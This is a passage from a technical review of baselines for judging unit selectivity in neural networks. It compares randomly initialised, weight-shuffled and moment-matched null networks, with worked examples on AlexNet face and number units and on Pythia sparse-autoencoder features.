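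In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units in the trained network were selective for one of the four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. For a layer of 4,096 units, that is about 1,460 units compared with 600. The average t statistic of the selective units was 13.4 in the trained network and 6.6 in the untrained one. With 288 images per category, these values correspond to d-primes of roughly 1.1 and 0.55.

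Prince and colleagues then tested the same units on 80 colour images per category, with more varied objects. The trained units kept their preferences, but the untrained ones did not. The untrained units' original preferences are unlikely to be due to chance, since the highest t among 4,096 units with no real preference would typically be only about 3.6. The untrained units must have responded to something that separated the categories in the first set of images but not in the second.

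Two later papers report similar results. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* describes candidate face and scene units in an untrained ResNet-50, a deeper image-recognition network, but their selectivity did not carry over to test images. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports category-selective units in trained networks but not in untrained ones. To count as selective, a unit needed a t above 7 and had to pass a check on separate images. The untrained units of Prince and colleagues averaged a t of only 6.6, so the threshold alone would exclude many units in a random network.

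Unlike these units, the face units of Baek and colleagues passed when tested on new images. The difference is probably not mainly due to the images used to find the units, because both groups drew on the same public collection of greyscale pictures, although Baek and colleagues modified theirs.

The two studies differed more in their new images. Baek and colleagues used new faces but list no new non-face images for this test, whereas Prince and colleagues replaced every category. A unit that responds to smooth round shapes may prefer almost any new face to the old chairs and flowers, but a new set of objects that includes balls and clocks could remove that preference. Baek and colleagues' colour photographs and computer-generated faces may also have differed from the old objects in brightness or contrast, which had been matched only in the original set.

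The two teams also measured success differently. Baek and colleagues reported that the face units, taken together, responded more to new faces. Prince and colleagues checked whether the units selected with the first images also had large positive t values with the second. A set of units can show a clear preference on average even if many of the individual units no longer have one.

Finally, the layers differ. A unit in the fifth convolutional layer applies a small filter at one position, while a unit in the fully connected layer has a separate random weight for every position, so its preference may depend more on where objects typically appear in the first set of images. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, but the change in non-face images seems the most likely cause. A stricter version of the first experiment would keep the same face units and replace all the image classes.

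The effect of training on the number of selective units also differed between the two experiments. Baek and colleagues found fewer face units after training, while Prince and colleagues found more units selective for the four categories combined. The experiments used different layers, training methods and tests, so neither result gives a general rule.

### Why beating a random network may prove little

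The difference between 35.7% and 14.6% may be evidence that the trained network learned about faces, bodies, scenes and words, especially given the test on new images. But training changes a network in many ways at once, and some of these changes can alter a pass rate without any learning about the concept. Random initialisation can therefore be a weak baseline for a claim about what the network learned, one that a trained network can beat for reasons unrelated to the claim.

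One such change is in sparsity, the share of activations that are exactly zero. Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured it in T5, a transformer language model, in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. About 50% of the activations they measured were above zero at initialisation, compared with 2.7% after training.

Much of this increase in sparsity during training does not depend on learning anything meaningful. Li and colleagues trained an image model on photographs with completely random labels, and in every layer fewer than 10% of activations were above zero. Sparsity also appeared when they trained on random images. They suspect that the optimisation process itself causes it, because the first training steps push activations down in a simplified model.

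Sparsity can affect the number of selective units. Suppose, for example, that before rectification a unit's responses to faces and to other images follow bell curves with a d-prime of 0.4. If the unit's average input is zero, it responds to half the images. After rectification, its average response is 1.65 times as large for faces as for other images, and its d-prime is 0.34. If its average input is two standard deviations below zero, it responds to only about 2.5% of images, close to the figure for trained T5. The ratio rises to 2.9, but d-prime falls to 0.12.

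The second unit would pass a test that requires twice the response to faces as to other images, and the first would not, although their preferences before rectification were the same. The first unit would be more likely to pass a cut-off on d-prime. Sparsity can therefore make the random baseline too easy or too hard to beat, depending on the measure.

The size of this problem varies by layer. In *Compressing DMA Engine*, Rhu, O'Connor and colleagues (2017) tracked AlexNet's activations during training. In the first convolutional layer, about half the activations were above zero throughout. In the other layers, this share dropped quickly and then partly recovered, and the fully connected layers were generally the sparsest. Prince and colleagues treated the values before and after rectification as separate layers, so a fully connected layer's own sparsity would not affect a count made before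 rectification, although sparser inputs from earlier layers could.

Some units in a random network may not respond to any test image, which lowers the baseline's pass rate. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports that higher layers used fewer of their units in the first batch of training data. Training later switched on some of the unused units, particularly in the higher layers. If a silent unit becomes active and happens to prefer one class, the number of selective units rises even if the network has learned nothing specific about that class. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many units in each network respond to any test image.

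A change in the average weight can have an even larger effect. Shu and colleagues noticed that the fifth-layer weights of the trained AlexNet were on average 0.13 standard deviations lower than those of the random network. When they shifted the random weights down, the beauty units disappeared before the shift reached that size.

Such a small shift matters because the inputs are rectified and therefore never negative. A shift shared by all the weights adds up across these inputs, while the random parts of the weights largely cancel. A fifth-layer filter in the standard AlexNet has 1,728 weights. If its inputs are rectified Gaussian values, a shift of 0.13 standard deviations lowers the unit's total by about three times the typical size of its random part, so most units are nearly inactive. The trained network evidently avoids this through its biases or the arrangement of its weights. Changing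 one property of a random network to match the trained one can therefore make the baseline worse.

The overall scale of the weights matters less in networks with only ReLU and pooling, as explained earlier, but it can matter in networks with biases or activation functions that level off. The shape of the weight distribution also matters, because if training leaves a few very large weights, a unit can largely copy the strong preference of one input instead of averaging it with many others.

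Batch normalisation, a common type of normalisation, complicates the comparison because it uses stored averages of past activations when researchers test a network. In a new network these averages are usually still at their starting values, so the layer does almost nothing, while in the trained network it recentres and rescales every channel. The two networks therefore differ in a step that the architecture diagram shows as identical. Researchers can reduce this difference by passing images through the random network to set the averages before testing it.

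### When it is the right comparison

The random network is a suitable baseline for claims about the total effect of training, even if its activations differ in sparsity from the trained network's, because it shows what the units did before training. If training makes more units selective by making activations sparser, that increase is part of training's effect, and a baseline matched to the trained network's sparsity would hide it. Comparing each trained network with its own starting weights, as Cho and colleagues did for number units, also removes the variation between random draws.

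The randomly initialised baseline is also useful when the trained network fails to beat it, as with Zhang and Wu's number units. When the trained network does beat it, the result is harder to interpret, because any of the general changes training makes might account for the difference.

Researchers can find out what caused a success by comparing trained networks with each other. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on three sets of photographs: a collection with recognisable faces removed, the full collection, and the full collection with an added class of faces. They pooled 2,452 face units from the first group of networks, 3,561 from the second and 3,585 from the third. Training reduced the number of face units in all three groups compared with the 4,267 from untrained networks, but exposure to faces increased it by almost half compared with training without faces.

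This second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing faces, because all the networks had become sparser and changed their weights during training. It is still imperfect, because the collection without faces had only 500 classes instead of 1,000 and was probably less varied in other ways too. A network trained on the same photographs with random labels would be another useful control, showing how many selective units appear when a network is trained without meaningful categories to learn.

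## The weight-shuffled network: what each kind of shuffle keeps and destroys

Shuffling a trained network's weights changes only their arrangement, whereas random initialisation also changes their values. If a layer has a few unusually large weights, or weights that average slightly below zero, the same is true after the shuffle.

### The procedure

The usual version treats each layer separately:

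1. List all the layer's weights, leaving out its biases.
2. Put the list in a random order.
3. Write the values back into the layer in that order.
4. Do the same for the other layers, with a new random order for each.
5. Run the selectivity test on the result, with the same images and cut-off as for the trained network.
6. Repeat with new random orders to see how much the pass rate varies.

The variation in the last step comes only from the shuffling, so a hundred shuffles of one trained network can't show how much the pass rate would differ in a second network trained from different starting weights.

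Researchers also have to decide which weights can be swapped with each other. Jang and colleagues write that they permuted the weights of filters in each convolutional layer of AlexNet. This could mean that they shuffled weights within each filter or across all the filters in a layer, and the two methods preserve different properties.

### Which weights trade places

A shuffle across the whole layer makes its units more alike, because each unit receives a random sample of the same values. If the values follow a bell curve and each filter has 1,728 of them, as in AlexNet's fifth layer, the weight norms of the shuffled filters (the square root of the sum of each filter's squared weights) will vary by only about 2%, however much they varied after training. The norm does not directly affect d-prime in a unit without a bias, but a unit with a large norm has more influence on the next layer, and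 this shuffle removes such differences in influence.

Shuffling each unit's incoming weights among themselves keeps their norm and their sum. The sum affects how active the unit is when its inputs are rectified. In a convolutional layer, this means shuffling the weights within each filter.

A filter is a stack of small grids of weights, one for each input channel, and some researchers shuffle only within each grid. This much milder shuffle preserves the total weight the unit gives each input channel, so if the unit prefers toilets because its strongest inputs come from toilet-selective channels, much of that preference may survive. A shuffle within grids can show whether the spatial layout of the weights matters, but it is a poor null for the preference itself. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, applied both kernel-wise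 and layer-wise shuffles to a face-recognition network to test how much the network depended on its trained weight structure.

A sign-preserving shuffle swaps only weights of the same sign, which leaves much of the learned pattern in place. If the weights are normally distributed around zero, the shuffled weights have a correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64, with the originals. The shuffled network is therefore closer to a damaged trained network than to one without learned structure.

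The remaining variant shuffles weights only among existing connections. It is for networks in which many connections are missing, for example because of pruning. An ordinary shuffle would also move the zero weights that represent missing connections, and so rewire the network. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026) used this variant in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, on a simulated network based on the 297 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. In separate controls, they moved only the signs of the weights, or rewired the connections while keeping each neuron's number of inputs and outputs.

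The table lists what each shuffle keeps. Its last row is the moment-matched null, which replaces the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

| Null model | Layer's set of values | Each unit's weight norm | Signs | Connection pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle across a layer | Kept | Lost | Totals for the layer kept | Lost |
| Shuffle within a unit's incoming weights, or a filter | Kept | Kept | Totals for each unit kept | Only the number of connections per unit kept |
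| Shuffle within one grid of a filter | Kept | Kept | Totals for each grid kept | Only the number of connections per grid kept |
| Sign-preserving shuffle across a layer | Kept | Lost | Kept in place | Kept if zeros stay in place |
| Shuffle over existing connections in a layer | Kept | Lost | Totals for the layer kept | Kept |
| Moment-matched null | Only mean and variance kept | Lost | Totals roughly kept | Lost |

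### A small example

Take a layer with three inputs and three units, where each row of the matrix holds one unit's weights:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -2 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that, compared with other images, faces raise the first input by 1 on average, lower the third by 1 and leave the second unchanged. Within each class, the inputs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Before rectification, a unit's d-prime for faces is then its first weight minus its third, divided by the norm of its weight vector. The top unit has a d-prime of (2 + 2)/3, or 1.33, and is the only one to pass a cut-off of 1.

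Here is one shuffle within units and one across the whole layer:

$$W_{\text{unit}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 \\ -4 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & -4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Row | Trained | Shuffled within units | Shuffled across the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | d′ = 1.33, norm 3.00 | d′ = −0.33, norm 3.00 | d′ = 1.21, norm 4.12 |
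| Middle | d′ = −0.33, norm 3.00 | d′ = 0.00, norm 3.00 | d′ = −0.89, norm 2.24 |
| Bottom | d′ = −0.60, norm 5.00 | d′ = −0.80, norm 5.00 | d′ = 0.22, norm 4.58 |

No unit passes after the shuffle within units and one passes by luck after the shuffle across the layer, so a single shuffle is a poor guide. Over all possible orders, the average pass rate is 11% for shuffles within units and 13% for shuffles across the layer, compared with 33% in the trained layer.

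### Exchanging whole units

Now suppose a researcher swaps the top and bottom rows of the trained matrix. The d-primes become −0.60, −0.33 and 1.33, the same three numbers in a different order, and one unit in three still passes. Exchanging complete weight vectors within a layer (whole filters, in a convolutional layer) can change which units are selective but not how many, provided the biases move with them, so it can't serve as a null for that layer. A researcher who missed this could find the same pass rate before and after the shuffle and wrongly conclude that selectivity doesn't depend on the learned weights.

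The order of units in a layer is arbitrary. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) points out that reordering the units along with their outgoing connections doesn't change the network's output.

If the outgoing connections stay where they were, the same exchange becomes a demanding null for the next layer. Each unit there keeps its weights but applies them to the wrong inputs, as if the columns of that layer's weight matrix had been exchanged. In the example, swapping the first and third columns reverses the sign of every d-prime, and no unit passes.

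Kumar and Najan (2026) proved in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* that reordering the columns of a network's final layer keeps the set of weights, the norm of each output's weights, and the matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Shuffling individual weights generally changes the singular values, so reordering columns comes closer to isolating one thing training produces, the fit between a layer and the layer before it.

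Kumar and Najan shuffled weight columns to test whether language models that predict a small network's output from its weights work through the calculation. In networks with eight hidden units, the column orders they selected changed the prediction for a median of 86.9% of random inputs. But in 8 of 60 small image classifiers, swapping a pair of columns changed no predictions on 10,000 test images. A swap can have no effect if, for example, both units are inactive or respond identically. Researchers who use this shuffle as a null should check that it changed the next layer's activations.

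### The moment-matched null

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, built moment-matched versions of Pythia, a family of language models. They replaced each weight matrix with values drawn from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. They also tested the models' actual starting weights, which are public.

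Heap and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. On standard measures of these features, the moment-matched models were more like the trained models than the models with their starting weights were. The difference was clearest in the L1 norm, a sum of absolute activations, for the larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that training had changed the size of the weights and that the moment-matched models preserved this change.

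Weights drawn from a bell curve with the trained layer's mean and variance can still lack its largest weights. Suppose a unit has 1,000 independent inputs that vary equally, with one weight of 3 and the rest having a standard deviation of 0.1. The large weight accounts for almost half the variance of the unit's weighted sum. If that input has a d-prime of 1.5 for faces and the others have none, the unit's own d-prime is about 1.0. In a moment-matched version, the largest weight would typically be about 0.47, and even if it fell on the face-selective input, the unit's d-prime would be only about 0.16. Shuffling keeps the weight of 3, so the unit's selectivity largely matches that of whichever input receives it.

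Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, show that large weights can still affect a weight matrix's singular values after shuffling. They shuffled the weight matrices of small networks element by element and examined the eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values up to a scaling factor. If a matrix's entries are unrelated and none is unusually large, these eigenvalues should lie within a range that random matrix theory predicts. In networks trained far beyond their best performance, some lay well outside it. Shuffling had removed the correlations between weights, so Prakash and Martin attribute these outliers to atypical values among the weights themselves.

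It is unclear how often this matters in practice. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) cites measurements of heavy tails (more extreme values than a bell curve has) in fully connected networks, but also an argument that the weights of large models stay approximately bell-shaped throughout training. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) describes the vast majority of weights in large models as bell-shaped but allows for outliers. For most matrices in such models, shuffling and moment matching may therefore give similar nulls. Researchers can check this by comparing each matrix's largest weights with those expected from a bell curve.

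A trained matrix whose weights have a bell-shaped distribution isn't necessarily random, because the weights may still be related to one another. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a simple Gaussian model fitted the weight matrices of digit-recognition networks well before training but poorly afterwards. The model also covers relations between weights, so heavy tails aren't necessarily the cause of the poor fit.

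### What positions, values and signs carry

A shuffle is a useful null only if the positions of the weights hold much of what the network learned. *Train-by-Reconnect* (Qiu and Suda, 2020) gives evidence that they do. Qiu and Suda sorted each unit's incoming weights by size for 4,096 units in one layer of VGG-16. The sorted lists were almost identical, so the units differed mostly in the order of their weights. They saw similar patterns in most layers and in every other trained image network they examined.

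Qiu and Suda then trained networks only by rearranging their initial random weights. They ran an ordinary training algorithm for a number of steps, ranked each unit's weights by the resulting values, and put the unit's original values into that order. This method reached a test error of about 0.24% on handwritten digits, slightly better than ordinary training, but ordinary training was usually slightly better on small colour photographs.

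This supports shuffling within units to remove most of what a network has learned. It also suggests that a shuffle across the layer would give a similar null wherever the units' sorted weights are alike, because each unit would receive nearly the same set of values with either shuffle. The evidence comes from image classifiers, and Qiu and Suda measured accuracy, not the selectivity of units. *Train-by-Reconnect* shows that good positions can be enough, but it doesn't show that trained values hold no information. *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* (2024) develops the theory of this kind of training and suggests tracking which weights change places to describe learning.

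In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained ResNet-20 on small photographs for 500 steps, kept a pruned version of the network, shuffled the remaining weights and continued training. They measured how severe each shuffle was by the standard deviation of the change in the weights.

| Weights exchanged | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Anywhere in the network | 0.144 |
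| Within a layer | 0.143 |
| Within a filter | 0.092 |
| Within a filter, same sign only | 0.049 |

"Filter" probably means a single grid here, because the paper separately reports that shuffling all of a unit's incoming weights performed the same as shuffling the layer.

After a shuffle across the network or within layers, further training gave no better results than restarting from the initial weights. Shuffling within filters did slightly less harm, and doing so while preserving the weights' signs did much less. The size of the change explains much of this. Larger changes generally led to lower accuracy across all the experiments, including those that only added noise (a correlation of −0.67).

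However, when Frankle and colleagues combined the signs from step 500 with the initial magnitudes, accuracy fell to the level of the initial weights. Combining the magnitudes from step 500 with the initial signs gave substantially higher accuracy. By step 2,000, the two combinations performed about equally well. Magnitudes and signs both contained learned information, and their relative importance changed during training.

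### One layer or everything below it

A unit's response depends on its own weights and on every layer between it and the input. A researcher can therefore randomise only the unit's layer, or that layer and all those below it. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, tried both on AlexNet. They compared responses to natural-looking textures with responses to noise images that had the same mix of coarse and fine detail, using a modulation index:

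$$M = \frac{r_{texture} - r_{noise}}{r_{texture} + r_{noise}}$$

In the trained network, the index averaged −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second. Laskar and colleagues then replaced the second layer's weights with random numbers between −1 and 1, averaging over 100 draws. With the first layer left as trained, the second layer's index fell to 0.05. When they randomised both layers, it fell to 0.01.

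The drop from 0.18 to 0.05 measures what the second layer's learned weights add when the first layer is already trained. The drop from 0.18 to 0.01 measures what training both layers adds. A null that randomises only one layer still receives learned features from the layers below it, so it can contain selective units that a fully random network would not. These numbers are averages across units, and Laskar and colleagues used fresh random weights, but a shuffle also requires choosing whether to randomise one layer or all of them.

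In a later version of the work, *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* (2020), Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz also shuffled the weights within filters. The shuffled network matched recordings from the monkey brain slightly better than a network with fresh random weights, but both matched poorly.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two widely copied schemes for randomising a network's layers. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and randomises one layer after another until the whole network is random. Independent randomisation applies to a single layer and leaves the others as trained. Adebayo and colleagues used these schemes to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels most relevant to a network's output, and found that some kinds of map hardly changed even when the whole network was random.

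In a study of unit selectivity, the cascade should start at the layer that contains the units and move towards the input. In a network that passes information in one direction, a unit in the fifth layer doesn't depend on the sixth, so randomising from the output downwards has no effect on it until the cascade reaches the fifth. Randomising the fifth layer first, then adding the fourth, and continuing down to the first is more informative. If the pass rate falls sharply when a particular layer is added, the units depended on learned weights in that layer, at least when everything between was already random.

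Replacing a layer's weights with new random values also differs from restoring its original starting values. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) compared the two in 100 digit-recognition networks with an average accuracy of 96.8%. Restoring the starting values of one of the second to fifth layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 6.3 percentage points. Drawing new values from the same distribution lowered it by about 87 points, to roughly the level of guessing. Restoring the first layer's starting values had a larger effect than restoring those of later layers, lowering accuracy by 40 points.

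This is probably because the other layers had adapted to those starting values during training and still fitted them. The starting values are therefore a poor choice for a null that changes a single layer, because they may keep part of the match between layers that the null should remove. Fresh random values or a shuffle would break that match. Resetting the whole network to its starting weights avoids the problem, because no trained layers remain.

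The effect can be different in networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer and add them back afterwards. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that redrawing the weights of one layer in GPT-2, a language model, often had little effect on its performance. The rest of the model could work without that layer's normal output, so the result doesn't show that the units inside the layer were unchanged. Skip connections also carry learned information from every earlier layer, so randomising one layer is an especially incomplete null in these networks.

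### Biases, normalisation, embeddings and attention

Researchers also have to decide how to handle parameters other than ordinary weights, such as biases. Training fits each bias to its own unit's weights. Shuffling weights across the layer can change the sum of a unit's weights, so its trained bias may be far too high or too low. Shuffling within units at least preserves that sum. Setting all biases to zero removes the mismatch but also removes a learned property, so the simplest course is to report results both with and without the trained biases.

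Batch normalisation creates a similar problem, because its stored averages no longer fit after a shuffle. As with a random network, researchers can fix this by recomputing the averages on ordinary images, starting with the layer nearest the input, since each layer's activations depend on those before it. Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, calculates new averages for every input, so it does not need this step. Both kinds usually also have learned scales and shifts, which researchers can keep or reset.

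A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Heap and colleagues built their null both with the trained embeddings and with random ones, because trained embeddings already contain information about words. If tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings, a unit with random weights may respond to all of them. Keeping the trained embeddings is reasonable for testing a claim about what the later layers learned, but not for a claim about the whole model. Another option is to shuffle whole embeddings between tokens, which keeps the learned similarities but assigns them to the wrong tokens.

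The attention layers of a language model combine information from different tokens. The query and key matrices together determine how much each token draws on the others, while the value and output matrices determine what information is passed along. These matrices can differ in scale, so it is better to shuffle each one separately than to pool their weights. Shuffling the query and key matrices may also leave attention spread almost evenly over the text, so that every later unit receives something close to an average of the preceding tokens. A unit could then lose its selectivity because of this averaging, even if its own weights were unimportant.

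### Networks that stop responding

A shuffled network can serve as a null without being a stage that learning passes through, as long as it keeps the properties it is meant to keep. Experiments on further training also partly answer the objection that its units have no particular relevance to learning because the network is neither trained nor a realistic starting point for training. When Qiu and Suda shuffled trained weights and then trained the network by rearranging them, it kept pace for about 25 passes through the data with a network that started from ordinary random weights, then stopped improving. The shuffled networks of Frankle and colleagues learned about as well as the same networks did from their initial weights.

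More seriously, shuffling may leave units silent. It can also saturate units whose activation function has an upper limit, so that their output stays near that limit for every input. Either fault makes the network a weak baseline for selectivity.

AlexNet shows how shuffling could silence a network's units. The average weight in its trained fifth layer is slightly low, which would silence most units if the biases or the arrangement of the weights did not compensate. Shuffling destroys the arrangement but keeps the low average, and a moment-matched null has the same average. Many units in the shuffled AlexNet of Jang and colleagues passed the test for number, so that network evidently was not silent, but shuffling may silence more units in other networks or with other choices of bias.

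Researchers can check for silence by comparing the trained and shuffled networks layer by layer. The most useful figures are the share of units that respond to at least one image, the share of images to which a typical unit responds, and how much its response varies between images. Researchers should also check that different inputs produce different patterns of activity. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports similar checks on the outputs of random language models. For models with rescaled random weights, it gives the entropy of the predictions, which measures how spread out they are, and the divergence between predictions for different inputs, which would reveal a model that made the same prediction for every input.

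If a shuffled layer fails these checks, the researcher can reset each unit's bias using images that are not part of the selectivity test. If the trained unit responds to 5% of those images, the researcher chooses a bias that makes the shuffled unit respond to 5% as well. This gives the two networks equal sparsity, but the shuffled baseline then keeps one more property that came from training.

Rescaling the weights can also confound the comparison. Churchland and colleagues found that their shuffles changed the spectral radius, the size of the largest eigenvalue, which affects how activity grows or fades as it circulates through a network with feedback. They followed the standard practice of rescaling every network to the same spectral radius, which meant multiplying the weights by a different amount for each shuffle. As they point out, a single scaling factor can't equalise both the spectral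 radius and the amount of rescaling, so their comparison reflects both the weights' new arrangement and their new scale.

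## How the choice of null changes the proportion of units that pass

No published study seems to count selective units under both a random-initialisation null and a weight-shuffled null with the same architecture, images and criterion. The evidence on how the choice of null changes the pass rate therefore comes from comparisons between separate papers, experiments on related measures and worked calculations.

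### Pass rates in published networks

A group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) has used both kinds of null, though not side by side. Its first results appeared in two abstracts for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* in 2020. Each used an AlexNet with shuffled trained weights, in which Jang and colleagues looked for number units and Song, Baek and colleagues looked for face units. The group's later papers on faces and other objects used randomly initialised weights instead. Cheon and colleagues, for example, drew theirs from a Gaussian distribution with a standard initialisation method.

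The table compares these results with those of other groups that tested untrained networks for number units. The bottom two networks have the architecture that Nasr and colleagues designed, and the others are AlexNets.

| Study | Weights | Concept | Units that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Trained, then shuffled | Number | 9.58% |
| Song and colleagues | Trained, then shuffled | Faces | Not reported |
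| Baek and colleagues | Fresh | Faces | 0.58% |
| Cheon and colleagues | Fresh | Toilets | 1.3% |
| Cho and colleagues | Fresh | Number | 7.7% |
| Zhang and Wu | Fresh | Number | 12.8% |
| Nasr and Nieder | Fresh | Number | 16.91% |

Number is the only concept with a pass rate for both nulls, and which null has the higher rate depends on the fresh network chosen. The shuffled AlexNet has a higher rate than Cho and colleagues' fresh AlexNet but a lower rate than the two fresh networks with the other architecture. Comparing the two AlexNets is fairer, but the gap of 1.9 percentage points could easily come from the images or from chance. Jang and colleagues give one figure with no spread. If the rate for number varied between networks as much as Baek and colleagues found for faces, where the standard deviation was about a quarter of the mean, two random networks would typically differ by about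 35% of the mean. The observed gap is 24% of the lower rate.

For number units, at least, both baselines seem to lead to the same conclusion, that training on objects does not raise the pass rate. In each of the three studies with fresh weights, the network trained on objects had a lower pass rate than the untrained one. The shuffled AlexNet's pass rate of 9.58% is also higher than the 5.7% that Cho and colleagues found in AlexNet after training.

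Jang and colleagues proposed a mechanism that would work in both kinds of network. As the number of dots rises, some units in earlier layers respond more and more strongly, and others less and less. In a simulation, they added up such rising and falling curves with random weights, and for each number they tested, some of the sums peaked at that number. Sums that peaked at small numbers had strong weights on the falling inputs and weak weights on the rising ones. Jang and colleagues found the same pattern of connections in the shuffled AlexNet. The mechanism needs only rising and falling inputs and some variation in the weights, so it doesn't matter much whether the weights are shuffled or freshly drawn.

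Networks with similar pass rates can still differ in tuning. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder found that the number units in their untrained network mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers, and about a third preferred the empty image. After training, more of the units peaked in the middle of the range. The average responses of the untrained units also varied more. The skew towards the extremes may arise because a sum of rising and falling curves peaks at one end unless the two kinds of input roughly balance. A shuffled network with a few very large weights might be even more skewed, because many of its units would copy a single rising or falling input, but this is untested.

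The pass rates for faces can't be compared even roughly. Song and colleagues tested faces against 15 other classes of image and Baek and colleagues against five, and that difference could change how many units pass even in the same network.

The face units in the shuffled network resembled those in fresh networks in other respects. Song and colleagues reconstructed the image that each unit responded to most, and found eyes, noses and mouths for the face units but no clear shapes for the unselective ones. A classifier distinguished faces from other objects better with the face units than with unselective ones. Some face units responded to faces at all five angles tested, and this tolerance increased from layer to layer. Cheon and colleagues later found units with similar tolerance in networks with fresh weights.

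### Why the spread of the weights mattered in only one experiment

Song and colleagues also built a second network, drawing each weight at random from the distribution of weights in the trained AlexNet. This null falls between the two main ones, since the weights are new but their distribution comes from training. When they reduced the spread of the weights to 52% of its trained value, the number of face units dropped abruptly. But when Baek and colleagues varied the spread of their randomly initialised weights, the number of face units hardly changed.

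Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change d-prime by itself, so something else in the second network must have stayed the same size, possibly the trained biases. A bias learned with the original weights would dominate weights half as large, so the unit would respond to nearly everything or to nothing.

The average weight is another possible explanation. Shu and colleagues report that the trained AlexNet's fifth-layer weights average 0.13 standard deviations below those of a random network. If the average stays the same while the spread falls to 52%, the shift grows to 0.25 standard deviations, which makes silent units more likely. Song and colleagues do not report how they treated the biases or the average, so both explanations are guesses. But the contrast suggests that a null that keeps some properties of the trained network can be more fragile than a fully re-initialised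 one.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the two nulls can give different pass rates for the same kind of unit. Suppose a linear unit has 100 independent inputs. Five of them respond to a concept with a d-prime of 2, and the other 95 do not distinguish it from anything else. Each input has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If the concept-selective inputs are numbers 1 to 5, the unit's d-prime is

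$$d' = \frac{2\,(w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 + w_5)}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_{100}^2}}$$

With Gaussian weights that average zero, the sum of the five weights has a standard deviation of √5 times that of a single weight, while the denominator is close to 10 times that of a single weight. The unit's d-prime therefore has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{2\sqrt{5}}{10} \approx 0.447$$

The distribution of d-prime is close to a bell curve, so about 26% of units have an absolute value above 0.5, about 2.5% above 1 and about 0.08% above 1.5.

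Now suppose training has left each unit with one weight so large that the others hardly matter. A shuffle within the unit keeps this weight but moves it to a random input. In 5% of shuffles, that input is one of the five concept-selective inputs, and the unit has an absolute d-prime of about 2. In the rest, the d-prime is close to zero. The pass rate is therefore 5% at all three cut-offs.

The pass rate falls more gradually as the cut-off rises in intermediate cases, such as when the large weight accounts for half the sum of the squared weights and the rest are Gaussian. It also falls more gradually after a shuffle across the whole layer, which distributes the large weights unevenly among units. In a large layer, about 37% of units would receive none of them, another 37% would receive one, and the rest two or more.

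| Weights of the null network | Above 0.5 | Above 1 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 26% | 2.5% | 0.08% |
| One weight with half the squared total, shuffled within units | 16% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| One dominant weight per unit, shuffled across the layer | 15% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| One dominant weight per unit, shuffled within units | 5% | 5% | 5% |

At a cut-off of 0.5, fewer units pass against the Gaussian null than against the shuffle within units, but at 1 and 1.5 more do. The two pass rates are equal at a cut-off of about 0.88.

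In a hypothetical trained layer, 10% of units pass at every cut-off. At 0.5, this is twice the rate for the shuffle within units but less than half the Gaussian rate, so comparison with the shuffle would suggest that training had increased the number of selective units, and comparison with the Gaussian null would suggest that it had reduced it. At 1.5, the trained rate is still twice the shuffled rate but about 125 times the Gaussian rate. A paper that reported only the Gaussian comparison at 1.5 would make the effect look enormous, although much of it comes from having a few large weights, regardless of their position.

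In this example, a moment-matched null behaves like a fresh draw, because the unit has no bias and matching the trained variance doesn't change its d-prime. Matching the trained average can change the pass rate, however. If the Gaussian weights average 0.13 standard deviations below zero, and a unit counts only if it prefers the concept, the pass rate at a cut-off of 1 would be 0.5% in networks that keep the trained average, compared with 1.3% in a fresh network.

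The example is simpler than a real network, where units have correlated inputs, many layers separate them from the image, and rectification can silence them. It also assumes the extreme case in which training produces a dominant weight in each unit. The nulls would differ less in layers whose trained weights are closer to a bell curve around zero.

### Trained and random language models

Heap and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of several nulls on the same networks, testing features found by sparse autoencoders in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each feature can combine many units of the language model, so the features are not themselves units.

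Heap and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
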